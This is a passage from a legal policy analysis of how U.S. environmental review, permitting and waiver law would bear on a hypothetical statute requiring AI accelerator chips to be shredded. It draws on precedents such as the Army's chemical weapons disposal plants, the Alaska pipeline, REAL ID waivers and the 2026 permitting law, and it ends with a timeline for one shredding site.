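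The Army's assessments for changes to its plants give some idea of how long a review takes. At Tooele, it published a draft finding of no significant impact for its mercury controls in March 2007 and the final one that September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. At Aberdeen, where it wanted to speed up destruction after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it published an assessment in May 2002. Both assessments covered work with live chemical agents, so an agency that started promptly should be able to assess a chip shredder in a few months.

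Federal plants could also face the unsettled legal question of whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit requires environmental review, which is at issue in a case from Guam argued on 7 October 2026. A shredding plant that qualified for the recycling exclusions would need no such permit, but a federal plant that buried or burned boards might.

### What the agency would have to study

The Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* 8–0 on 29 May 2025. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, and an appeals court had faulted the board for not studying the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Supreme Court found that the appeals court had erred by not giving the board substantial deference and by requiring it to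 study separate projects at other times and places. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) concludes that the ruling gives agencies more discretion over their studies and limits what judges can review.

The ruling does not allow an agency to ignore its own project's effects merely because they appear later or farther away. For a chip programme, the study would have to cover dust, lead, noise and lorry traffic around the shredding plants, but not a factory that might one day make replacement chips or the power stations that would sell less electricity.

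Smelters are a harder case. If owners sold their shreds on the open market, the smelter's emissions would come from a private business, not the federal project. But if the agency signed a contract to send the shreds to a particular smelter, people living nearby could argue that smelting was part of the federal project. Port Arthur residents were in a similar position when the Army sent Newport's waste there. A judge today would probably accept the agency's choice if it gave a sensible reason, so the agency would be wise to write a few pages about the smelter.

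### Agency procedures and emergencies

For decades, one set of regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, governed how all federal agencies carried out NEPA. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Council had no authority to issue binding rules, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the Council to rescind the regulations (Venable, *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations*, 2026). The Council withdrew them in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026.

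Each agency now follows its own environmental review procedures, so Congress's choice of agency would affect the paperwork. The Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments all published new procedures in mid-2025, but none wrote them with the destruction of private computers in mind. The 2026 law gives agencies until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. A chip statute could avoid confusion by naming one lead agency and the procedures it must use.

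The old regulations also had an emergency clause, under which an agency could agree on "alternative arrangements" with the Council and act before finishing its study. Agencies now rely on their own emergency clauses. In April 2025, for example, the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures for energy projects that allow about 14 days for an assessment and 28 for a full statement.

Courts may not accept every claimed emergency. In 2008 the Council approved alternative arrangements so that the Navy could keep training with sonar off California, after a judge had restricted the exercises to protect whales. The judge thought the Navy had created the emergency itself by not preparing its environmental documents in time. The Supreme Court later ruled for the Navy on other grounds. A government that began its environmental study only after signing a chip treaty with a 120-day deadline could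 face the same criticism. It could avoid this by starting the study during the negotiations.

### The permitting law of December 2026

The new law is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA. Congress wrote it mainly for power lines, pipelines, mines and power plants, but it changes NEPA lawsuits in general. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the main changes, which took effect when the President signed the law:

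- Opponents have 150 days to sue, where they previously had up to six years.
- Only people who raised the issue during the public comment period, and who allege direct harm, can sue. This part applies to comment periods after 3 December 2026.
- If the study is defective, the court can only send it back to the agency, and the project continues in the meantime.
- A possible NEPA violation is no longer enough for a preliminary injunction.

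The 150-day limit on filing suit would matter least to a chip programme. Destroying a million accelerators might take only about seven weeks, so an opponent who used the full period would file after the chips had been destroyed. The ban on injunctions would matter far more, because only an injunction could stop the destruction in time.

Supporters of the law point to the delays that lawsuits cause for energy projects. Joule Post cites a Breakthrough Institute review in which agencies won 71 percent of appeals over energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years. The chemical weapons plants lost far less time to litigation. One likely reason is that a private developer's lenders may refuse to pay for construction while a case is pending, whereas Congress financed the Army's plants. A chip programme would need little new construction, so a pending case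 would probably delay it less than it would a wind farm.

Opponents regard the new rules as close to a repeal. Sankar (2026), an Earthjustice lawyer, argued in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that NEPA is almost impossible to enforce without real court remedies. Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who analysed the bill as introduced, expected agencies to put as little effort as possible into their studies, since a bad one would no longer endanger the project. But he conceded that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a defective study, because the agency usually reached the same decision again.

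Seventeen state attorneys general raised legal objections in a letter of 9 November 2026. C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supported the bill, replied that reasonable people and states could weigh the questions differently. No court has yet interpreted the law. NEPA cases now go to the federal appeals court where the project is located, but a national order to shred chips has no single location. Opponents and the government could therefore spend the first weeks arguing about which court should hear the case.

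Data-centre owners might also try to use a section of the law that, according to More Than Just Parks, protects private projects holding all their federal permits. With six exceptions, an agency cannot revoke or materially change those permits. If a court finds that an agency interfered in bad faith, the government owes the permit holder 25 to 50 percent of its development and construction costs. An owner could argue that shredding the computers makes the building's permits worthless. The argument is weak, since the permits themselves would not change and a later, more specific statute normally prevails over an earlier general one. But the sums are large enough that somebody would try it, and Congress could rule it out in one sentence.

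### The Army's programme-wide and site studies

A programme-wide study covers the questions that all sites share, and a shorter study for each site adds the local facts. The Army began its programme-wide study in January 1986 and finished it in January 1988. It considered burning, neutralisation, heating without air, dumping in the deep ocean and nuclear explosions, and chose to burn the weapons at the depots where they were stored. In its February 1988 decision, the Army also announced that it would miss the 1994 deadline because it wanted 15 to 18 months of tests on Johnston Atoll before any other plant started.

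For each site, the Army first checked whether local conditions contradicted the national study. At Anniston, this check lasted from July 1989, when the Army issued its report, to April 1990, when it certified the result to Congress. It included a review by Argonne National Laboratory. The Army began the full site statement only after that certification, and finished it in May 1991. Tooele's statement took about four months from draft to final version. Umatilla's took much longer because the Army suspended it while the National Research Council examined alternatives to incineration, and the Army did not reach a decision there until January 1997.

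This split, which lawyers call tiering, saved the Army from repeating the national analysis eight times. It also meant that decisions about plants still running in the 2000s rested on research from the 1980s. The plaintiffs pointed to newer findings about dioxin, mercury in the mustard agent, faulty agent monitors and the success of neutralisation at Aberdeen, and demanded that the Army supplement its old statements.

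The plaintiffs also had a procedural reason to ask for supplements. The six-year limit for challenging the 1988 statement had run out in early 1994, and the limit for challenging Tooele's had run out in August 1995. By the time of the first federal suit over Tooele, in May 1996, the plaintiffs could no longer easily argue that the statements had been wrong when the Army wrote them, but they could argue that the statements had since become outdated.

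The Army answered the new findings in "records of environmental consideration", internal reviews that explained why it did not need to supplement an environmental impact statement. The plaintiffs objected that reviewing one site at a time hid the combined effect, because incinerators that each emitted little dioxin might together emit too much. But the federal court in Washington accepted the site-by-site reviews as ordinary tiering. It relied on the Supreme Court's 1989 warning that agencies could never finish a decision if every new finding required a supplement.

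### What a demand for a supplement could achieve now

The regulation that spelled out the duty to supplement is gone, along with the rest of the Council's rules. The duty probably survives in some form, because the Supreme Court's 1989 decision also relied on NEPA's purpose, which an agency would defeat if it stopped considering environmental harm once it had published a statement. The 2023 amendments also let an agency rely on a programme-wide study for five years unless substantial new information appears, and after that only if it re-examines the study. Under that rule, the Army would have had to re-examine its 1988 statement in 1993, before any mainland plant was ready.

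The 2026 law weakens such claims because, according to More Than Just Parks, an agency no longer has to consider research published after its review begins. Most of what the plaintiffs cited against the Army was research or operating experience that came after its review had begun. A court might still hold that a supplement is a new review with a new starting date, but the plaintiffs would then have to persuade it that the agency should have begun a supplement. If they won, they would get a better review, but the chip destruction would continue in the meantime.

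A chip programme would also leave little time for supplements, which are pointless once the action is over. The Army's plants ran for years, long enough for the science to change, but a batch of chips would be gone in weeks or months. Supplements could matter for a slower programme, such as the supervised disposal of retired chips under MIRI's draft, or if shredding turned out to release something unexpected.

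The five-year rule could help a government that expected to need the chips destroyed at short notice, as under Greenblatt's proposal. An agency could study shredding in advance, hold a public comment period, and update the study every few years. Data centres use a few models of nearly identical machines, so one study could cover most of the country, with a few pages added for each plant.

If a review ended within a few months, people near a shredding plant would have much less time to build public pressure, which can influence Congress even when lawsuits fail. Bookbinder notes that the NEPA process gave environmental groups time to organise and inform the public. Opponents of the Army's incinerators lost nearly all their NEPA claims, but public concern led Congress to pay for the search for alternatives.

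### An injunction against shredding chips

Since NEPA alone no longer supports a preliminary injunction, opponents of a chip programme would need another claim to get one. They could argue that the agency had exceeded its powers under the chip statute, that a plant lacked an air permit, or, under RCRA, that its dust endangered the neighbours. Under the bill as introduced, plaintiffs relying on another environmental statute would also have had to show a "substantial likelihood" of winning, which is more than courts normally require.

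The plaintiffs would then have to satisfy the usual injunction test. In the 2008 Navy sonar case, decided after the Tooele and Newport rulings, the Supreme Court made clear that plaintiffs must show irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible.

The balance of hardships would be very different for chips than it was at Tooele. The court there had found that storing the weapons was far riskier than burning them, so an injunction would itself have endangered people. Chips that are switched off and locked in a warehouse cannot leak as chemical weapons can, so a judge would want to know why destroying them could not wait another two months.

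The government's best answer would be that a company, a thief or a later administration could put stored chips back into use within days. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips across borders. But the judge could deal with much of this risk by ordering the owner to disconnect the chips and keep them under seal and guard until the ruling. The government would then have to explain why that was not enough, perhaps because the foreign inspectors did not trust the guards.

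Its other argument would rest on the treaty. If each country destroys its chips in step with the other, a short injunction that paused American destruction could lead the other country to pause too. Plaintiffs could reply that the United States missed its chemical weapons deadline in 2012 and the treaty survived. That reply is only partly convincing, because Russia was also late and neither country was likely to gain a decisive advantage by keeping ageing shells for a few more years. A country that kept its AI chips for six months longer than its rival, however, might gain a great deal.

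Judges tend to defer to the government on questions like this. In the sonar case, the Supreme Court accepted that the sonar might harm whales but still lifted two restrictions on the Navy's training, because it gave great weight to the admirals' view of what the fleet needed. Judges would give similar weight to a senior official's sworn statement that a pause would endanger the agreement. They would give it less weight if the government was behind schedule, or if no chips had yet been shredded in the other country.

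### The loss of working hardware

Chip owners would seem to have a stronger claim of irreparable harm than the residents of Tooele did. The Army could have stopped burning weapons if it had lost at trial, but nobody can restore a shredded chip, and the whole batch could be shredded before a court had read the briefs.

Environmental law, however, gives almost no protection to this interest. NEPA concerns the physical environment, and federal courts have generally refused to let companies use it to defend purely financial interests. An impact statement must describe "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources, but since 2023 this requirement has covered only federal resources. Privately owned chips would not qualify, though chips that the government had bought might. Even then, the agency would only have to describe the loss and could go ahead with the destruction.

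NEPA's statement of national policy also encourages recycling of resources that can run out. An environmental group could argue that destroying working chips wastes the large amounts of energy, ultrapure water and rare metals used to make them. Smelting the shreds would recover the copper and gold, but not the effort of making the chips. The argument is a fair criticism of the policy but a weak legal claim, because Congress would already have decided that the chips must be destroyed, and an agency does not have to study alternatives that the statute forbids.

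The scope of the review would also depend on the statute's wording. If the statute required only that chips be put "beyond use", the agency could shred them, disable them or store them under seal, and a study would have to compare these options. Plaintiffs could then at least make the agency explain why it preferred shredding, which they could not do if the statute required physical destruction.

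The owners' real protection is the Takings Clause, which normally gives them money afterwards but does not let them stop the destruction, because the Supreme Court has held that courts should not block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation. At about $30,000 per H100, the loss is large but easy to calculate, and any H100 can replace another. A small company could still argue that it would go bankrupt before it was paid, or that money would not help if the treaty also banned the sale of new chips. Congress could weaken the first argument by paying owners when they handed over their chips.

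## Legal means of lifting environmental requirements

A President can exempt a federal facility from waste and air rules without asking Congress, but only for a limited time, and most of these exemptions would not cover a private company that shreds chips. Congress can go much further. It has ended the litigation over two specific pipelines, and it has let a single cabinet member set aside any law that slows building border barriers. It can also take the milder approach of keeping environmental standards but limiting how long agencies and courts can take to apply them. The remarks on chips below apply these precedents to a hypothetical statute.

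### Presidential exemptions

Four presidential powers matter most here.

| Power | Who can be exempted | What the President must determine | Length | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCRA, section 6001 | Waste facilities of executive agencies | "Paramount interest of the United States" | 1 year, renewable | All law other than waste law |
| Clean Air Act, section 118 | Emission sources of executive agencies | The same | 1 year, renewable | Standards for new plants; most hazardous-pollutant standards |
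| Clean Water Act, section 313 | Discharges by executive agencies | The same | 1 year, renewable | Standards for new plants and for toxic discharges |
| Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | Any fixed source, including private ones | Technology is not available, and national security | 2 years, renewable | State rules; the rest of the Clean Air Act |

The RCRA exemption can lift state and local waste requirements as well as federal ones, including the need for a permit. According to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the President cannot grant it merely because an agency lacks money, unless the President asked Congress for that money and Congress did not provide it. Until 2000, the President also had to report every exemption to Congress each January, with reasons.

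The Clean Air Act exemption has larger gaps. A new federal incinerator or smelter would still have to meet the national standards for new plants of its kind, and the President could lift the standards for hazardous pollutants only under the stricter test in section 112(i)(4). The U.S. Code also lets the President exempt classes of military property that are "uniquely military in nature", which could cover a tank or a fighter aircraft but is unlikely to cover a shredder.

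NEPA has no equivalent exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002) explains that courts have refused to read a general defence exemption into the statute, although they may consider national security when choosing a remedy. In 1971 a federal appeals court had serious doubts about the impact statement for an underground nuclear test but declined to stop the test.

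### Why the Army applied for permits instead

The Army's incinerators were executive-branch facilities, so a President could have exempted them from state waste permits. Bobrick considered this in 1993 and called the exemptions "not politically viable", citing a conversation with a lawyer for the Senate Armed Services Committee. He could imagine using one in a real emergency, such as part of the stockpile suddenly deteriorating. Otherwise he thought there was plenty of time to get the permits, since Congress had just moved the deadline to the end of 2004. The Army kept applying for state permits after that, which an exemption would have made unnecessary.

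The exemptions were also poorly suited to plants that took years to build and run, because the President would have had to make a new determination every year. Each determination would have reopened the argument with the state, and a new President could have let the exemption lapse with the plant half built. An exemption also would not have protected the program from the NEPA claims that made up most of the federal lawsuits.

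Presidents have used the RCRA power much more narrowly, to protect classified information. In the 1990s, two lawsuits accused the Air Force and the EPA of violating hazardous-waste law at a secret base near Groom Lake, Nevada. According to the White House text of 1996, President Clinton exempted the base only from rules that would have required the disclosure of classified information to unauthorised people. A federal appeals court held that the exemption and the government's privilege to withhold state secrets together barred both suits, as ELR's *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) records. The exemption lasts one year, but the White House granted it again in 2003, so it can continue for a long time if presidents keep renewing it. A chip programme might use a similar exemption to hide where the government was storing seized chips.

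Bobrick's political judgement may also be out of date. In April 2026 President Trump used the parallel power in the Clean Water Act to exempt jet fighter training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from many water rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Issues Presidential Determination to Support U.S. Air Force* (2026) describes this as removing "unnecessary obstacles" to training. The exemption lasts for one year from 20 April. It leaves the standards for new sources and toxic discharges in place, as the statute requires.

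These three powers cover only executive agencies' facilities, emission sources and discharges. The President could therefore exempt a shredding plant that the government built on a military base. He could not exempt commercial recyclers if the law instead required companies to send their chips to the ones they already use.

### Exemptions for private plants since 2025

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act governs hazardous pollutants such as mercury, lead compounds and benzene. Its exemption clause covers private companies, and no President had used it before 2025. On 12 March 2025 the EPA invited companies covered by any of nine recent rules to email an exemption request by the end of the month (EPA, *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*). ProPublica obtained 3,000 pages of those emails, and its article *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air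 Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) reports more than 180 exempted facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico.

The President granted the exemptions in short proclamations. The one for chemical manufacturers, published in the Federal Register as *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources To Promote American Chemical Manufacturing Security* (2025), contains a few general paragraphs on supply chains and the two determinations that the statute requires. It states that the technology needed to comply with a 2024 rule does not exist "in a commercially viable form", and it postpones each of the rule's deadlines by two years. Until then, the plants must still meet the standard that applied before the 2024 rule.

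In 2025, the exemptions covered about a third of the country's coal-fired power plants, every coke oven and one of the two operating copper smelters that process ore. In July 2026, the President exempted about twenty more chemical plants. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026) criticizes these exemptions for coming only days before the plants had to start complying.

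Environmental groups have brought five lawsuits in the federal district court in Washington. A lawyer for one of the groups sets out their case in Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026). Some power plants and sterilisation plants had already reported emissions low enough to meet the new limits, so the technology was evidently available to them. The EPA had concluded that coke oven plants would not face significant immediate difficulty in complying, but six weeks later the President determined that the technology was not available. Some of the lifted requirements were for regular leak checks rather than technology.

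The government mainly argues that courts cannot review the President's determination. It has also argued that the groups lack standing, the right to bring a case, because they did not show that every exempted chemical plant harmed them (Kim 2026, *Trump Says Court Can't Review Rule Delay For Chemical Cos*). The suits were still pending in August 2026. The groups seem to have the stronger argument on the facts, at least for plants that already met the limits. But if the court agrees that it cannot review the determination, those facts will not matter, and the two conditions in the statute will restrain a President very little.

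Even then, the power would do little for chip destruction. It lifts only federal limits on hazardous air pollutants, and a shredder with good filters would probably emit too little for the strictest of those limits to apply. A smelter might benefit more, but it would still need state permits and have to keep lead in the surrounding air below the national limit.

The administration has also tried to protect SpaceXAI by seeking the dismissal of a lawsuit in which the civil rights organisation NAACP claims that the company's smokestacks violate the Clean Air Act. In October 2026 a judge ruled that the administration could not have the case dismissed at will, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026). This is only one court's ruling, but it suggests that a President can lift a requirement for a private plant only if a statute allows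 it.

### Exemptions from Congress for the military

Congress can grant permanent exemptions, but it has been selective, even for the armed forces. Starting in 2002, the Defense Department asked for exemptions from several environmental laws that it said were interfering with training. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)*, Congress granted exemptions from the laws on migratory birds and marine mammals, and from the designation of military land as critical habitat for endangered species. It did not grant the requested exemptions from RCRA, the Clean Air Act and the Superfund law. GAO's *Military Training* (2008) concluded that environmental laws had affected some training, but that the department had not made a sound case for further exemptions.

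The exemptions Congress refused were from laws that protect people's air and water, which may explain the difference. Those laws would also apply to a programme to destroy chips.

### The Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act

In 1973 Congress took a more direct approach to an 800-mile oil pipeline across Alaska. Environmental groups had sued in 1970, shortly after NEPA took effect, and a federal judge had issued a preliminary injunction against the permits. The Interior Department then wrote a long impact statement. In February 1973 an appeals court stopped the project again, this time because the pipeline needed a wider strip of federal land than a 1920 law allowed. The court did not decide the NEPA question.

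A month after Arab states began an oil embargo, Congress enacted a law that settled both the width of the strip and the NEPA case, although it could have dealt with the width alone and let the case continue. The Act directed officials to issue the permits "without further action" under NEPA, treating the existing impact statement as enough. It also barred courts from reviewing those permits under any other law, except for claims that an action violated the Constitution or went beyond what the Act authorised, which had to be brought within 60 days. A court could not block a permit until it had reached a final judgment.

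The litigation was effectively over. Builders started work in 1974, and oil began to flow in 1977.

In return, the Act made the pipeline's owners liable to people along the route for damage, without proof of fault, up to $50 million per incident. It also set up a fund to pay for spills from the tankers that carried the oil onwards. The Interior Department had already finished its environmental impact statement, so Congress ended only the dispute over whether that statement was adequate, not environmental review itself.

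### The REAL ID Act

The REAL ID Act of 2005 gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the broadest of these powers. The Secretary can waive "all legal requirements" as necessary to build border barriers and roads quickly, and has "sole discretion" to decide what is necessary. An earlier version, from 1996, covered only NEPA and the Endangered Species Act. A waiver takes effect as soon as the government publishes it in the Federal Register, without a hearing or comment period.

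In 2007 a federal judge temporarily stopped construction of a fence in a protected river area in Arizona because she thought the government had probably violated NEPA. Sixteen days later the Secretary waived about twenty laws for the project, including NEPA, RCRA and the Clean Air Act, along with state laws on the same subjects. The environmental groups then argued that the waiver was a repeal, which only Congress can enact, and that Congress had handed over its own power by giving the Secretary so little guidance. The judge rejected both arguments. She found that the waived laws had not been repealed, because they still applied everywhere else, and that the goal of building barriers quickly gave the Secretary enough guidance.

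Later challenges have also failed. Opponents can bring only constitutional claims against a waiver, and must do so within 60 days. If they lose, they can only ask the Supreme Court to hear an appeal, which it has declined to do each time. California took a different question to an appeals court, whether the statute covered barrier projects near San Diego, but lost in 2019.

Much of the land along the Rio Grande in Texas is private, so even with the waiver power the government had to buy it or take it through the courts and pay compensation. Some of those cases lasted for years. A chip programme with the same kind of waiver could face similar disputes over payment, although the government can often take possession before a court settles the price.

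### The Mountain Valley Pipeline

The third Act rescued a gas pipeline of about 300 miles through West Virginia and Virginia. The region's federal appeals court had repeatedly thrown out the project's permits, mostly because agencies had not properly studied the effects on streams, forests and endangered species. By 2023 the developer had built most of the pipeline but could not finish it.

Section 324 of the Fiscal Responsibility Act, the law that raised the federal debt limit in June 2023, approved all the federal permits the Mountain Valley Pipeline needed. It gave the Army 21 days to issue any that were missing. It also took away the courts' power to review the permits, even in pending lawsuits. It still allowed claims that section 324 itself was invalid or that an agency had gone beyond it, but only in the federal appeals court in Washington.

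In July 2023 the regional appeals court nevertheless ordered construction to stop while it considered whether Congress could do this. The Supreme Court lifted those orders within about two weeks, without giving reasons. In August the appeals court dismissed the cases, and the pipeline opened in June 2024. Under the law, the developer still had to meet the conditions in its permits, and Virginia's inspectors continued to fine it for letting soil wash into streams.

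Section 324 worked because there were already permits to approve, and the Alaska law relied on an impact statement that the department had already written. If Congress passed a chip destruction law before anyone had applied for permits, it would have nothing to approve. It would have to waive the requirements in advance, as the REAL ID Act allows, or pass a second law after opponents sued.

Congress has also given chip factories a narrower exemption from NEPA. Under a 2024 law, federal subsidies for them do not count as major federal actions in some cases, such as when construction began by the end of that year. The factories must still comply with air, water and waste laws.

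### Changing the law during a lawsuit

All three laws affected existing disputes, which raises the question of whether Congress was deciding cases that belong to the courts. The leading case on this question is the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society*.

That case arose from disputes over logging in the old forests of Oregon and Washington, where the northern spotted owl lives. Environmental groups had sued under several laws, including NEPA. In 1989 Congress passed temporary logging rules, which banned cutting in certain areas. It declared that following these rules would satisfy the legal requirements at issue in the pending cases, which it identified by name and number.

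An appeals court found this unconstitutional under a Civil War-era precedent, *United States v. Klein*, which bars Congress from telling courts how to decide a case without changing the law. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Congress had changed the law. Logging that might have been illegal under the old rules was now legal if it followed the new ones, and judges still had to decide whether the government had followed the new rules. Congress had named the cases only to identify which requirements it meant.

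The distinction can look thin, because Congress knew who would win, but drafters can follow it by changing the legal standard rather than telling a court what to find. A law stating that "shredding under this Act satisfies NEPA" would be fairly safe. A law ordering a court to find a particular plant's dust harmless under the existing standard would be much riskier.

Congress also cannot reopen a case that the courts have finally decided, as the Supreme Court held in 1995. But that rule mainly protects judgments for money. An injunction controls future conduct, so the court normally has to lift it if Congress changes the law behind it. Congress could therefore allow chip shredding to resume within months of a judge stopping it.

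### Dates, deemed permits and on-site work

Congress can set a deadline for an agency's decision instead of waiving the law altogether. How well this works depends largely on what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Under the 2023 changes to NEPA, a project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new deadline, normally within 90 days, but the project must still wait for the agency to decide. The Clean Water Act is stricter with states that review federal permits for their effect on water quality. If a state does not act within a year, the federal agency can issue the permit without the state's approval.

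The strongest version treats a missed deadline as approval. If a local government does not decide within 60 days on a request to add certain equipment to an existing mobile-phone mast, federal rules deem the request granted. Local governments in Maryland challenged this as an intrusion on state power. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015 because the permit takes effect under federal law without any action by local officials. This matters for a chip-destruction law because the Constitution bars Congress from ordering state officials to issue a permit, but lets it make their permit unnecessary.

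A permit deemed granted because the agency missed its deadline may cover a plant that nobody has checked. Agencies can also avoid automatic approval by refusing an application just before the deadline, or by declaring it incomplete so that the review period never starts. A drafter would have to define a complete application and decide which standards apply when the agency has written no conditions.

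RCRA has long contained a temporary deemed permit. When a change in the law brings an existing plant under the permit requirement, the owner can notify the EPA, apply for a permit, and keep operating as if the plant had one until the agency decides. Plants with this "interim status" must meet separate operating standards. If a chip law or a new rule classified shredded circuit boards as hazardous waste, recyclers already processing them could use interim status, but plants built afterwards could not.

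Under the Superfund law, a cleanup that takes place entirely on a contaminated site needs no federal, state or local permit, but it must generally meet the pollution limits that a permit would have imposed. Courts usually cannot hear challenges to the cleanup plan until the work, or a distinct stage of it, is finished. A chip destruction law could likewise waive permits for shredding at data centres but keep the pollution limits. An inspector would then check dust and waste against a published standard, and no office would have to approve each site beforehand.

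### One permit and one standard

A single federal permit removes the risk that one state holds up a national programme. Bobrick's draft statute would have done this for the chemical weapons plants by giving the EPA the final decision on their permits. But it set no deadline for the EPA, so permits could still have been delayed, at one federal office instead of eight state offices. It also left NEPA unchanged, so it would not have prevented the NEPA claims that opponents later took to federal court.

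Uniform standards are less drastic, because states would still issue permits but would all apply the same rules. In February 1997 GAO suggested that Congress consider standardising environmental requirements for chemical weapons disposal, and a House subcommittee discussed the idea at a hearing that March, according to Hinton. GAO then marked the suggestion as implemented, but it had asked Congress only to consider the change, and states kept their own rules. Standardisation might have removed Kentucky's demand for zero health risk and Oregon's duty to choose the best available technology, but it would not have fixed technical problems such as the faulty conveyor at Johnston Atoll.

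Drafters would have to specify whether a uniform standard is a minimum or a maximum. RCRA sets a minimum, so California can classify more circuit boards as hazardous waste than the EPA does. To stop states from adding requirements, Congress would have to explicitly forbid stricter rules or rely on courts to infer that they are forbidden, as courts did in the Pueblo case after four years of litigation.

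Short filing periods leave every requirement in place and limit only how long opponents can wait before suing. The Alaska and border laws allow 60 days, and the permitting law of December 2026 allows 150 for NEPA claims. Even 60 days is too long for AI chips, because a batch takes seven weeks to shred and could be destroyed before the period ended. Congress would have to set a period closer to two or three weeks or let people sue before the shredding starts. If the period were much shorter than that, people might not have a fair chance to learn of the decision and find a lawyer, and a court could object on constitutional grounds.

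### Claims that survive a waiver

Congress can suspend its own statutes and displace state law where the Constitution gives it power to act, but it cannot suspend the Constitution. The Alaska and border laws expressly allowed constitutional claims, and the Supreme Court has warned that a law barring such claims from every court would raise a serious constitutional question.

Constitutional rights would protect chip owners much more than neighbours. An owner could still demand compensation under the Takings Clause, or a fair procedure for disputing whether the law covers a particular chip. Federal courts have not recognised a constitutional right to a clean environment, so people who live next to a shredder would have little basis for a constitutional claim. Some state constitutions, such as Montana's and Pennsylvania's, contain such a right, but a clear federal statute would override it.

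A waiver of permits and reviews does not by itself remove liability for injuring people. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium from an Oklahoma plant. The Court held that her estate could seek damages under state law, including punitive damages, even though only the federal government regulates nuclear safety. On the same principle, a person whose well or lungs were contaminated by a chip-shredding plant could sue even if Congress had waived every permit the plant needed.

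Such a claim would be harder to make against the government than against a private recycler. People can sue the United States for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement, such as where to put a plant. A contractor that followed detailed federal specifications may also have a defence. Congress must be explicit if it wants to remove injury claims altogether, and it has sometimes provided another source of payment when doing so. For example, a 2005 law protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines from most lawsuits during a declared public health emergency and sends injured people to a federal compensation fund. The Alaska law, by contrast, made it easier to recover money from the pipeline's owners if the pipeline leaked, even though it also made the project harder to stop.

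## The case for waiving, streamlining or keeping the requirements

Waiving environmental law would save no time at a recycling plant that already has the permits and capacity to shred AI chips. It could save several months at a plant whose air permit has to change first, but a firm deadline for the state's decision would save most of those months too. The case for a full waiver depends on how often plants would need permit changes and how strongly chip owners would resist. The designs and dates below apply current law to a hypothetical statute.

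### Four designs for a statute

| Design | What it removes | Who bears added risk | Lawsuits it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, with recyclers that already hold permits | Nothing | Nobody | Breaches of the air permit; imminent danger under RCRA |
| Same standards, with deadlines and deemed permits | A state's power to delay by not deciding | Neighbours of a plant that no official has checked | The same, plus disputes over whether an application was complete |
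| One federal rule on metals, dust, batteries and coolant | State permits and stricter state limits | Residents of strict states such as California | Challenges to the rule itself; breaches of it |
| Full waiver | Waste, air, workplace and environmental review rules | Workers and neighbours | Constitutional claims; injury claims, unless Congress bars them |

Owners could demand compensation under all four designs. None of them would affect the consent that foreign governments require for imports of circuit-board scrap.

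Existing law would place few requirements on a chip-destruction programme. The recycling exclusions make a hazardous-waste permit unnecessary, and NEPA would probably not apply if Congress only ordered owners to use a lawful recycler. The recycler would still have to remove the batteries, comply with its air permit and keep lead and beryllium dust below workplace exposure limits.

A single federal rule would suit chips better than it would have suited chemical weapons, because AI data centres use a few models of nearly identical machines, while the Army's sites held different agents and munitions. Bobrick reports that Senate staff considered having the EPA develop a uniform approach for the Army's plants, which the states would enforce, but decided to let the Army seek permits case by case. However, one court order against a single rule could stop every site at once.

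A full waiver could be broader than its supporters intend. If Congress copied the border law's phrase "all legal requirements", an official could suspend the permit rules that cause delay and also the limits on workers' exposure to beryllium, which can permanently scar the lungs.

### One shredding site under each design

Suppose one existing recycling plant shreds the trays from a data centre with 100,000 accelerators. At 72 accelerators and 27 trays to a rack, that makes 37,500 trays weighing about 940 tonnes. The timeline rests on these assumptions:

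- Day 0 is the day the statute takes effect. Owners must shred their chips, and no federal agency approves sites or methods, so NEPA does not apply.
- Arranging contracts, guards and inspectors takes 30 days under every design.
- Fifty people work eight hours a day, seven days a week. Each needs half an hour to remove a tray and strip off its cooling plates and batteries.
- The shredder handles 5 tonnes an hour, so it keeps pace with the workers. Transport adds no time.
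- If the recycler's air permit is too small, it files a complete application on day 0. The state takes 180 days under existing law. With a fixed deadline, the permit takes effect after 45 days.
- The federal rule is already in force on day 0, and the plant can register during the 30 days of preparation.
- A chip counts as destroyed once it is shredded.
- If a court stops the work, it does so for 38 days, as long as a 2026 injunction against border construction in Texas lasted.

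The dismantling takes longest:

37,500 trays × 0.5 hours ÷ (50 people × 8 hours a day) ≈ 47 days

The table gives the day on which the plant shreds the last chip.

| Design | Permit large enough | Permit too small | Permit too small, and a court stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 77 | 227 | 265 |
| Deadlines and deemed permits | 77 | 92 | 130 |
| One federal rule | 77 | 77 | 115 |
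| Full waiver | 77 | 77 | 115 |

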